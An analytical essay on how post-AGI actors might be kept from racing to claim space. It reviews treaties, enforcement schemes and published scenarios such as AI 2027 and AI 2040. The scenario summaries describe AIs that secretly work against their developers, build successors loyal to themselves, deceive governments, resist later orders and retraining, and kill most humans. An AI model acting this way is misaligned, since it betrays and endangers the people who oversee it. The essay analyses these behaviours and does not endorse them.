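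Escrow is one possible deterrent. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing environmental treaties deposit large sums that they lose if they cheat, and Assadi suggests extending this to peace treaties. For space, no deposit on Earth would be nearly large enough. In the launch example, a power that is certain to face no response gains 0.4 of everything within reach by leaving. Escrow might still restrain governments whose citizens care more about their homes than about galaxies, but it would not restrain an AI system or a small sect that left nothing behind.

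The parties could also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement on their own. Each party would then have to be sure that the other had not tampered with them. A 2015 programming contest illustrates the difficulty. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winner altered how many bytes of data the program compared, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A country could have used this to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi notes that a programming language designed for mathematical proof might have blocked the trick. But he warns that if future AI systems resemble today's, their workings may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us.

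Some communities enforce a division without any outside power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones, and they policed the system themselves. Rivals could draw lots for stars too, but it would be hard to take turns because the first occupant would be building there. Policing would also be harder, because neighbours would see somebody in the wrong place only years later.

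### Rules that travel with the probes

If enforcement from a distance is too slow, an enforcer could travel with each probe. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry an ASI "nightwatchman". The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation rather than a forecast. At the destination, the nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor industry and new AI systems, stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman, and enforce rules against racing so that settlers did not use up their resources to gain a little speed.

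Each colony could otherwise govern itself. Forethought thinks this level of control is close to the minimum needed to prevent catastrophe, but says it would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would stick to a narrow set of rules.

The rules have to survive being copied to a vast number of colonies. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all colonies to be well below one. If settlers reach 10²² stars and we want only a 1% chance of any failure, each nightwatchman can have at most a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of failing over its lifetime. Machines can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so random mistakes may be manageable, but comparing copies won't reveal a design flaw that all of them inherit.

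Using several designs would keep one flaw from disabling all the nightwatchmen, but it would raise the chance that at least one design is bad. If each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, ten independent designs have almost a 10% chance of including one. A possible compromise is to put two different designs on every probe and require both to approve a departure. If the flaws are independent, both designs would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. But the two might disagree, leaving the colony with two superintelligences in conflict.

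Preventing a resource race would probably take less than the near-perfect reliability that Forethought wants. A rogue colony can only grab unclaimed stars while some remain nearby, so a failure after its neighbours have settled does much less harm. Forethought sets the higher standard partly because a reckless colony might destroy the universe or create suffering on a vast scale.

The nightwatchmen must be aboard from the beginning because, Forethought warns, a rogue colony might outrun or overpower one sent later. Slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves might safely travel without one, but nobody knows how fast or capable a probe can be before it needs one. The proposal applies only beyond the Solar System, so it does not cover the asteroids or the Sun. A defector would also launch without a nightwatchman, so somebody must already control launches for the proposal to work. It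 is therefore a way to extend an order to other stars after that order has survived competition within the Solar System.

### Forbidding settlement altogether

A government that can control launches may ban them all. Hanson's blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, written partly as an invitation to storytellers, predicts a struggle between authorities who forbid expansion and rebels who want to evade them.

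He expects a fairly strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations have been growing in size and scope and most people want more governance of big problems. That government might regulate population, competition between companies and the drift of values. An independent colony could undo this regulation by growing without limit and outcompeting industries at home. The colony would also lower the status of the people in charge. Ruling it from home would be very hard, since distant settlers could not take part in decisions without slowing everything down. The government might therefore ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

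Hanson's strongest reason is that one lasting failure can cancel every success, and each new colony adds another chance for one to break away. But the ban has the same problem. If the chance of an escape is one in 10,000 each year, a ban has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. A commenter on the post noted that people escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce the number to zero forever.

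The case for a temporary ban is stronger. On Ord's figures, a thousand-year pause would put almost nothing out of reach, and it would give time to agree on a division and design a reliable nightwatchman. The pause would be hard to end, though, because a government that banned settlement to protect its control would have the same reason to extend the ban. Hanson adds that staying home would leave a civilisation badly placed if it ever met an expanding one, but he doubts that a danger perhaps a billion years away would weigh much against immediate concerns.

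### How likely is any of this?

Assadi is interested in futures that almost nobody would choose but that come about because competition rewards them. He gives farming as a past example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

He sees three ways to avoid such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence that lets each group ignore its competitors. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, then the chance of that future is at least

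P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier remedies have failed. Someone who puts each at 50% has to accept at least a 12.5% chance. To bring the bound below 1%, we would have to be about 80% confident in each remedy, given the failure of those before it.

For a race into space, this probably understates the problem, because strong defence makes it more rewarding to reach unclaimed stars first. Defence could protect an actor that stayed at its own star, but it wouldn't stop others from taking the rest. If we drop defence from the list, the same 50% guesses leave a 25% chance that nothing restrains the race.

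Assadi also cautions that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside rival to compare it with, and that even one lasting a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time ahead. Impermanence is less worrying here, because a launch authority would only have to last until the stars were divided and the nightwatchmen were on their way.

### The law in 2026

Existing treaties are far too weak to stop an actor from expanding first. The foundation of space law is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which 113 countries had joined by 2023. Article II bans national appropriation by claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. Other articles make governments responsible for what their companies do in space and liable for the damage they cause. But a country can withdraw on one year's notice. If its industry doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger by the end of that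 year.

The treaty does not settle whether taking material counts as appropriation. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own, use and sell the resources they extract, while disclaiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that also recognise rights to extracted resources. The distinction between owning ore and owning an asteroid makes much less sense for self-copying machines that take the whole asteroid apart than for a small mine, because the machines' owner would end up with all of the asteroid's material without claiming the asteroid.

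The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of non-binding principles that more than 60 countries have signed, take the same view of extraction. They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, where others are supposed to coordinate before entering. The 1979 Moon Agreement instead makes the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and calls for an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. The agreement entered into force in 1984 (the Belfer Center incorrectly writes that it never did), but fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and none of them is a major space power.

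| | Asteroids | Orbits around the Sun | Other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | No country may claim one; lawyers dispute mining | No country may claim one; no cap on collectors | Same ban, with no means of enforcing it |
| US act of 2015 | Citizens own what they extract | No rule for sharing them | No geographical limit on the right to extract |
| Artemis Accords | Extraction allowed, with safety zones | Not among the places listed | Not among the places listed |
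| Moon Agreement | Common heritage, for its few members | No rule for sharing them | Covers only the Solar System |

The gap in the middle column is the most serious, since a Dyson swarm consists of objects in solar orbit. No rule limits how much sunlight one owner may collect, or stops it from building closer in and shading everyone else. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already allocates radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites around Earth. This is a precedent for sharing orbits, but nobody has extended it to orbits around the Sun.

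Registration has a similar weakness. Every object launched into space is supposed to be on a government's register, so other countries know which government to complain to. But the rules date from the 1970s and were written for spacecraft that come from Earth, so they don't mention a craft that another craft built on an asteroid.

### Racing for the Moon, and for the terms

Governments are already competing within these gaps. In March 2026 NASA announced a 20-billion-dollar programme to establish a permanent outpost on the Moon. It plans to return a crew there in early 2028, before Chinese astronauts arrive. China plans its own base by the mid-2030s and is working with Russia to recruit partners for a rival research station. Thailand and Senegal have joined both the American and Chinese camps. NASA has also bought small amounts of lunar soil to set a legal precedent for trading in it.

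The Belfer Center lists orbital data centres among the contests under way. These would run computers on sunlight in space, which gives companies a commercial reason to put large solar collectors there. A one-gigawatt centre near Earth would need about two and a half square kilometres of panels at 30% efficiency. Those panels would capture a trivial share of the Sun's output, but a company that learned to make them from lunar or asteroid material would have much of what it needed to start a swarm.

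Government subsidies for space companies may already be affecting how space resources will be divided. In *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, Davies, Francois and Polanco (2026) ask why governments fund technology that their companies could use against rivals, when the governments would have to pay for the damage. They compare the present to the age of the East India Company, which at one point had more than 260,000 soldiers.

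In their model, two governments each have one company. Each government first announces a subsidy for building "gunships", which stand for any means of taking resources from a competitor. The governments then negotiate a treaty that bans gunships and divides the resources of space. If the talks fail, the companies build fleets and fight, and each side's expected share of the resources equals its share of the gunships. This is the contest function from Dai's game with *r* equal to 1. Under the treaty, each side gets what it could expect without one, plus part of the saving from not building fleets.

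Suppose the governments bargain equally well, and the cost of a fleet rises with the square of its size. If one country can build any given fleet at a quarter of the other's cost, it would build twice as many gunships, and the treaty gives it two-thirds of the resources. If their costs are equal but only one government offers to pay half of its company's bill, that government gets about 52.5%. If both offer to pay half, they split the resources evenly. Yet neither wants to withdraw its offer, and the offers cost nothing because nobody builds gunships under the treaty.

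Davies and colleagues conclude that today's technological leaders will probably dictate how the world shares space, despite the Outer Space Treaty's promise that exploration will benefit all countries. They suggest that governments work through companies because the treaty restricts states but does not mention private forces. This legal advantage looks smaller than they suggest, because the treaty's "peaceful purposes" clause covers the Moon and other celestial bodies, not open space, and governments must authorise and supervise their companies anyway.

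The larger problem is that the model assumes everyone keeps the treaty. In practice, a government may have to build part of the fleet and its launch capacity before rivals believe it could expand, and it will still have both after signing the treaty. A country that could plausibly reach the asteroids first can demand a larger share for agreeing not to go, so it has a reason to develop the machines that the treaty would have to restrict.

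## Whether published post-AGI scenarios explain why nobody expands first

Most published pictures of life after AGI stop before anyone has to divide up space, but a few describe how it would happen. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Who is able to launch?
2. Would the others see a launch in time?
3. What would they do about it?
4. What share of space does the order promise each actor?
5. What binds the probes after they leave?

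A scenario's answer counts as explained if the scenario describes something that would keep anyone from expanding first. It counts as assumed if the scenario depends on nobody expanding first but gives no reason to expect this, and as absent if the scenario never raises the question.

A scenario can often reasonably leave out why nobody expands into space first. Energy use on Earth can double only about ten times before it reaches a tenth of incoming sunlight, and until then most actors do about as well by building at home. A scenario that ends after three doublings therefore needs to say very little about Dyson swarms. But if an author claims that an order will last forever, the scenario needs a much fuller explanation, even if it covers only a few years.

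### The bargain in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. An American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. The story then splits on whether a committee votes 6–4 to slow down or to carry on.

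In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds more trustworthy systems, ending with a superintelligence called Safer-4. In July 2028, while the US and China are building robot armies, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it cares nothing about China and wants to do research forever and gradually colonise the stars for resources. Safer-4 expects to help Americans and their allies fill the universe with utopian colonies. Both could use any amount of territory, so a treaty that gave either of them 1% would not satisfy it.

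In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide space according to their power. Safer-4 gets property rights to most of it and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 replace China's government in exchange for a few percent more of space. A note to the scenario compares the process to a game-theoretic calculation but does not give the numbers.

By then OpenBrain has half of the world's AI computing power and China has about a tenth. As a rough calculation, suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the rest divided five to one, so that Safer-4 could expect 67% and DeepCent-2 13%. If they avoid fighting and split the saved fifth equally, Safer-4 gets 77% and DeepCent-2 gets 23%.

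Because neither AI trusts the other to keep the bargain, they design a new AI together, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. They also design chips that can run nothing else, and both countries replace their old chips under international monitoring. The public believes this enforces an ordinary peace treaty. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat its own country's machines.

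This is a serious answer to the commitment problem, because the stronger side hands its power to a machine that will keep the bargain even if that side changes its mind. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an essay on whether AIs would respect human property, independently describes the same device, in which two AIs could jointly oversee the construction of a third that both trust. It argues that humans could not make such deals because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that cheats them. DeepCent-2 might have the same difficulty, since Safer-4 is more capable and could hide a flaw in their joint design.

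The handover is also riskier for DeepCent-2. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power, China has 20, and each unit counts equally in a fight. If the United States breaks the treaty after replacing a fraction *r* of its chips, it has 100(1 − *r*) units on its side, against China's 20 and the 100*r* American units already running on treaty chips. It keeps the advantage until it has replaced 40% of its chips, whereas China is outnumbered from the beginning. Both sides upgrade their datacentres in step so that they finish at about the same time. A note says that they could replace the most important chips first to deter early cheating, but the simplest fix would be for the United States to replace its first 40% before China replaced any.

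### Hidden datacentres and hidden mines

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both sides to keep some secret computers, but they have good reason not to worry. AI research needs so much computing power that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's chips would do research only about 5% as fast. The country also couldn't make more chips for it without a factory that somebody would notice.

A hidden mine on an asteroid is different because it can grow, though how much this matters depends on the timetable. *AI 2027* has economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to about eight months. The two AIs make their deal in July 2028, and the rockets start launching around 2030. A self-copying mine hidden in space at the time of the deal and growing at that rate would be only about eight times its original size two years later.

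This order of events helps the treaty, because enforcement is in place before space industry is large. In the same story, the number of robots could eventually double in weeks. If industry doubled every month from the beginning, the hidden mine would double 24 times in those two years and grow 16-million-fold.

Leicht raises a related problem in *Escape velocity*. Much of the computing capacity that companies build in the 2030s could be in space, but plans for stopping a runaway AI usually involve datacentres on Earth, where governments can send troops or cut the power. The treaty in the slowdown ending handles this better than most plans because its enforcement begins in the chip factories, so treaty chips run Consensus-1 in orbit as they do on Earth.

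This fails once a factory in space can make its own chips, as every self-replicating probe eventually must. Consensus-1 would presumably install itself on the new chips if it already ran the factory, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe any probe or say what runs it. We therefore have to assume that Consensus-1 would bind the probes, though the story could easily support that.

### What is left for the public to decide

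In 2030, after a bloodless coup in China, countries join a federal world government that uses the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control. People begin to settle the solar system and prepare to go further. The ending does not specify who may launch, or whether a colony could refuse to obey the new government.

A note in *AI 2027* lists decisions that people still have to make collectively, and the first is how to allocate property rights in space. It refers readers to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond Earth as a grand challenge. But in the scenario, the two AIs have already divided space, and later orders cannot override Consensus-1, the machine that enforces the division. In the rough calculation above, voters could decide only what happens to the American side's 77%. If they chose to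 give every person on Earth an equal share of all of space, Consensus-1 would have to stop them.

The White House knows this, since Safer-4 accurately reported the discussion. China's leaders heard a cover story, and the treaty's public version was designed to please both countries. An order whose real terms are secret may last as long as its enforcer does, but it's hard to count on citizens' support once they learn those terms.

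Kokotajlo and colleagues also leave open who controls the AIs on the American side. A committee of executives and officials might hand its power to Congress or keep it indefinitely. If the committee kept power, a few people would decide every launch. If Congress took over and control then spread to the public, there would be many more possible launchers to watch.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't present the society of 2030 as permanent, and they expect much more dramatic change by about 2035. They make a stronger claim about the treaty, which they say has averted war "for now, and perhaps forever".

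### The ending with no rival

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. By 2028 Agent-5 has captured the company and much of the government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs persuade both countries to replace them with a shared successor, also called Consensus-1, that will supposedly serve everyone. In this ending, it inherits the goals of the two AIs and no one else's. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it "has no rival".

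In this scenario, a side that defects when the handover to the new AI is 30% complete has to fight that 30% of its own machines as well as all of its opponent's. If each side started with 100 units, the defector would have 70 against 130. Either side could still hide datacentres, but once most of its machines run the new AI, those machines are bound to find and expose them.

In the race ending of AI 2027, robots have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by 2030. An AI called Consensus-1 then kills nearly all humans with biological weapons and spreads through the solar system. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and built rings of satellites around the Sun. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the figure used in the plan to take Mercury apart, one trillion tons would make enough collectors to catch more than ten times the sunlight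 that reaches Earth, if they orbited at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

This world is terrible, but its order is nearly stable. The two AIs that could have raced have merged into one, and nobody is left with the means or motive to leave Earth before it does. The order could still break down far from Earth. A radio signal from Earth would take more than four years to reach a copy of Consensus-1 at Alpha Centauri, and about 25,000 years to reach one at the edge of the galaxy. The copies have no reason to race one another if they keep the same goals, but if some of them change, frontier selection could begin among them. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and few scenarios would extend that far.

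### A treaty for the 2030s

The same team, the AI Futures Project, published its recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the deal involves a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. Thomas Larsen, who also worked on the earlier scenario, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

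The slowdown applies to AI, not to the rest of industry. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that still roughly doubles every year. Ten yearly doublings would multiply it by about a thousand. If energy use grew at the same rate, the world would be using roughly a tenth of incoming sunlight by 2040. Pressure to move industry into space would therefore build during the last years of the slowdown, before a superintelligence exists to help enforce the agreement. To last until 2040, the agreement would have to cover asteroid mines and solar collectors as well as datacentres.

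*AI 2040* covers space in an epilogue and a separate supplement. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, people receive permanent claims on cosmic resources that they can trade for assets on Earth, so the wealthy end up buying other people's galaxies. A tenth of the resources might go to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, or releasing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

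The critic calls this a good future overall but thinks permanent inequality is a mistake. One of the critic's arguments bears on whether people would keep to the agreement. Usable energy eventually limits how long a mind can run, and 1,000 galaxies contain roughly 1,000 times as much of it as one. If people value extra years of life about equally, a person with one galaxy would have a reason to want 1,000. Many private citizens would then value resources roughly in proportion to their amount, as the Eudaimonians do. They would be more tempted to break the agreement than people who wanted resources only for luxuries such as a bigger house, who might be content with a tiny share of space because extra luxury soon stops mattering.

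Tradable claims could also weaken the agreement over time. The critic compares them to the vouchers that gave ordinary Russians shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold their shares cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. A country whose citizens had sold most of their galaxies would have less to lose by launching, even if every sale was voluntary. The critic proposes banning sales, as the law already does for organs. A ban would keep each party's stake in the agreement from shrinking. For people who worry mainly about defection, that may be a better argument for the ban than equality.

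The critic's alternative is less reassuring because it would leave almost everything unallocated. It would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. The first region contains at most about 17 million stars, less than 0.01% of the stars in the Milky Way. The original proposal leaves 70% unallocated even after the millennium tranche.

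In both cases, somebody has to stop early launches throughout the wait. A probe that left at 0.99c on the first day would be 990 light years away when the millennium tranche came up for allocation, and its owner might already have settled part of the prize. Another reader pointed out that people could break later rounds by cloning themselves or having many children who share their goals. The critic suggests counting all of a person's clones as one entity. If claims were allocated per person and nobody enforced such a rule, a group that doubled its numbers ten times would multiply its claim by about 1,000, so groups would race to reproduce as well as to launch.

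The supplement acknowledges some of these pressures. According to the critic, it warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic replies that letting people convert existing wealth into galaxies has exactly this effect.

### Would anybody honour the claims?

*On owning galaxies*, an essay on the same forum, gives reasons to doubt that property in space would survive. Superintelligent AIs might have agreements among themselves that exclude humans, and even an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. A reply grants that survival isn't obvious but argues that it is possible. Companies currently train AI to follow a written specification in the spirit they intended, and an AI trained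 this way might well keep the property rules it was given.

Claims between galaxies would be hard to enforce even if every AI respected property. Forethought imagines two distant traders, Andy and Earl. Earl has kept his side of a bargain for 2 million years by running hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, when he learns that Andy has cheated. Earl can stop, but Andy has already benefited for 2 million years, and the news may take even longer to reach Andy's other potential partners. Reputation therefore does little to enforce a trade at that distance.

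The supplement's solution is the nightwatchman on each probe, which would also enforce the owners' rights. This makes *AI 2040* the only one of these scenarios that specifies what binds the probes. But the nightwatchman's rules have to be ready before departure. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* notes that the supplement bans torture and slavery, but that, according to the supplement, working out the precise limits might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI". The reader also asks what exactly a negative experience is. If the first probes leave before anyone has answered such questions, their nightwatchmen will have either vague rules or the power to write their own. This is another reason to delay, but only if nobody else leaves in the meantime.

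### Several companies, one month apart

In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026), the leading company has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only a month behind it going into 2027. If space industry doubled every year, a month's lead in it would make the leader about 6% larger than either competitor. If it doubled every month, the leader would be twice as large as either, and would get half of any stock of asteroids that all three used up.

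A reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes how Consensus-1 would divide space if it ruled Earth. Agent-4 could use at most 25% of the resources in space, and the Chinese system, Deep-2, at most 50%. Humans would get the rest through markets, where companies could, for example, buy the right to mine an asteroid and sell what they make. Consensus-1's robotic police would enforce the rules.

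How the police treat a captured launcher matters more than the exact shares. In the earlier launch example, a launcher got 90% of everything if nobody responded and 30% if somebody did. Under those terms, Agent-4 would launch even if it were certain to be caught, because 30% is more than its 25% share. If the police took everything from a captured launcher, Agent-4 would need at least a 28% chance of escaping to gain from launching. Deep-2 would need 56% because its share is larger, so the smaller partner is the greater risk.

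So a world that begins with several near-equal powers again ends with a single enforcer. The scenario may be right that superintelligent rivals would choose this, since it saves them a fight. But then even this scenario doesn't show a lasting balance among independent powers in space.

### Worlds that stop earlier, or claim more

Some scenarios end before the question of who expands first arises. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a world where AI capabilities hit a hard ceiling and small, local models spread instead. It has two endings, one resilient and one chaotic, both set in 2029. Nobody in that world has AGI, so nobody is able to expand first.

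A story that spans only a few years can still include a lot of growth, though. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a society of ems, which are human minds emulated on computers. He expects this era to last only a year or two, with the economy doubling about once a month. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach a tenth of the sunlight that hits Earth within the first year. Better efficiency could postpone this, but the question of who gets the Sun might still come up before the era ended.

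Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* covers only the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and mostly concerns health, poverty and governance. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes that a coalition of democracies will gain a clear lead in AI, keep military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join. Most of this needs no theory of space, but his hope that the lead might become lasting, an "eternal 1991", does. A lead in chips could help the coalition reach the asteroids first. Without some promise about space, that prospect would give countries outside the coalition a strong reason to go before the lead became permanent.

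Nick Bostrom's singleton is a concept, not a scenario. He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. An agency that let a defector escape would not meet this definition. The definition describes what a government would have to achieve, but it doesn't explain how the government could watch a million asteroids.

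Max Tegmark imagines a dozen possible aftermaths of AGI in his book *Life 3.0*. In his libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights. Property rights can keep the peace over things that somebody already owns, but they don't settle who gets an unclaimed star, and a rule of first possession rewards whoever leaves first. In his gatekeeper scenario, a superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building another one. This removes the most capable rivals, but ordinary robots might still be able to mine asteroids and copy themselves, so a slower race could continue.

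| World | Who can launch | Seen in time | Response | Promised share | What binds the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Assumed | Assumed | Explained on Earth, assumed in space | Explained for the AIs, absent for humans | Assumed |
| *AI 2027*, race | Explained | Explained | Explained | Explained | Assumed |
| *AI 2040* | Assumed | Assumed | Explained | Explained | Explained |
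| Near-equal companies | Assumed | Assumed | Explained | Explained | Assumed |
| Bostrom's singleton | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Absent for unclaimed stars | Assumed |
| Amodei's coalition | Assumed | Absent | Assumed | Absent | Absent |

The column on detection is the weakest. Only the race ending explains detection, and it can do so because almost everyone else is dead. The column on shares is stronger than one might expect. Writers who consider space tend to focus on who owns it and give less attention to how anyone would notice a mine growing too fast.

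### One sentence for the treaty

The slowdown ending is close enough to consistent that a single added sentence would repair most of it:

*Every machine that can copy itself runs Consensus-1 wherever it goes, and the agreed shares apply to whatever it reaches, no matter who sent it.*

The first half determines who can launch and what constrains the probes. A factory on an asteroid could make its own chips, but Consensus-1 would run the factory and install itself on them. The second half removes the incentive to arrive early. If an American probe reached a star first, DeepCent-2 would still own 23% of it, so neither side would gain by sending a faster probe or leaving a year sooner.

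To remove the incentive to expand first, the treaty needs to both fix each side's share and put Consensus-1 aboard every probe. If it put Consensus-1 aboard but gave resources to whoever reached them first, both sides could still race legally, and Consensus-1 would protect whatever the winner took. If it fixed the shares but let each side run its own probes, the side that arrived first would have no reason to hand over the other's share.

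Detection is the remaining problem. An illegal mine that starts at a millionth of the size of the treaty's industry needs about 20 doublings to match it, even if the treaty's industry has stopped growing. If inspectors have a chance *c* of finding the mine during each doubling, it survives undetected with probability (1 − *c*)²⁰. With a 23% share, DeepCent-2 would cheat only if it had more than about a 26% chance of getting away with it, assuming that success would win it 90% of everything and failure would leave it with nothing. To deter it, inspectors would therefore need only about a 6.5% chance of finding the mine during each doubling.

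That is much easier than finding every hidden mine at once. A cheat could improve its odds by starting with a larger mine, but a larger mine would be easier to find. If industry doubled every month, the inspectors would need that 6.5% chance every month, or more than a one-in-two chance over a year. They would also need a separate way to deal with a cheat who sent one small probe to another star instead of building a mine. Consensus-1 could settle the nearby stars early for both sides, and under the added sentence neither side would lose by allowing this.

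The repair would make the bargain of July 2028 very hard to change. Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later orders, so every star it reached would be divided 77–23 between the heirs of two AIs, whatever anyone later thought was fair. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* prioritises keeping options open over steering towards a particular future. An expiry date would help, but as it approached, each side would have a reason to prepare for a race the day after. A better compromise might be to let the division change whenever both sides agree, with the old shares staying in force until then.

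The same sentence would do little for Amodei's coalition, because it and its rivals have no machine that both trust. They would have to build one first, and its designers would have to convince governments that could not check the work themselves.
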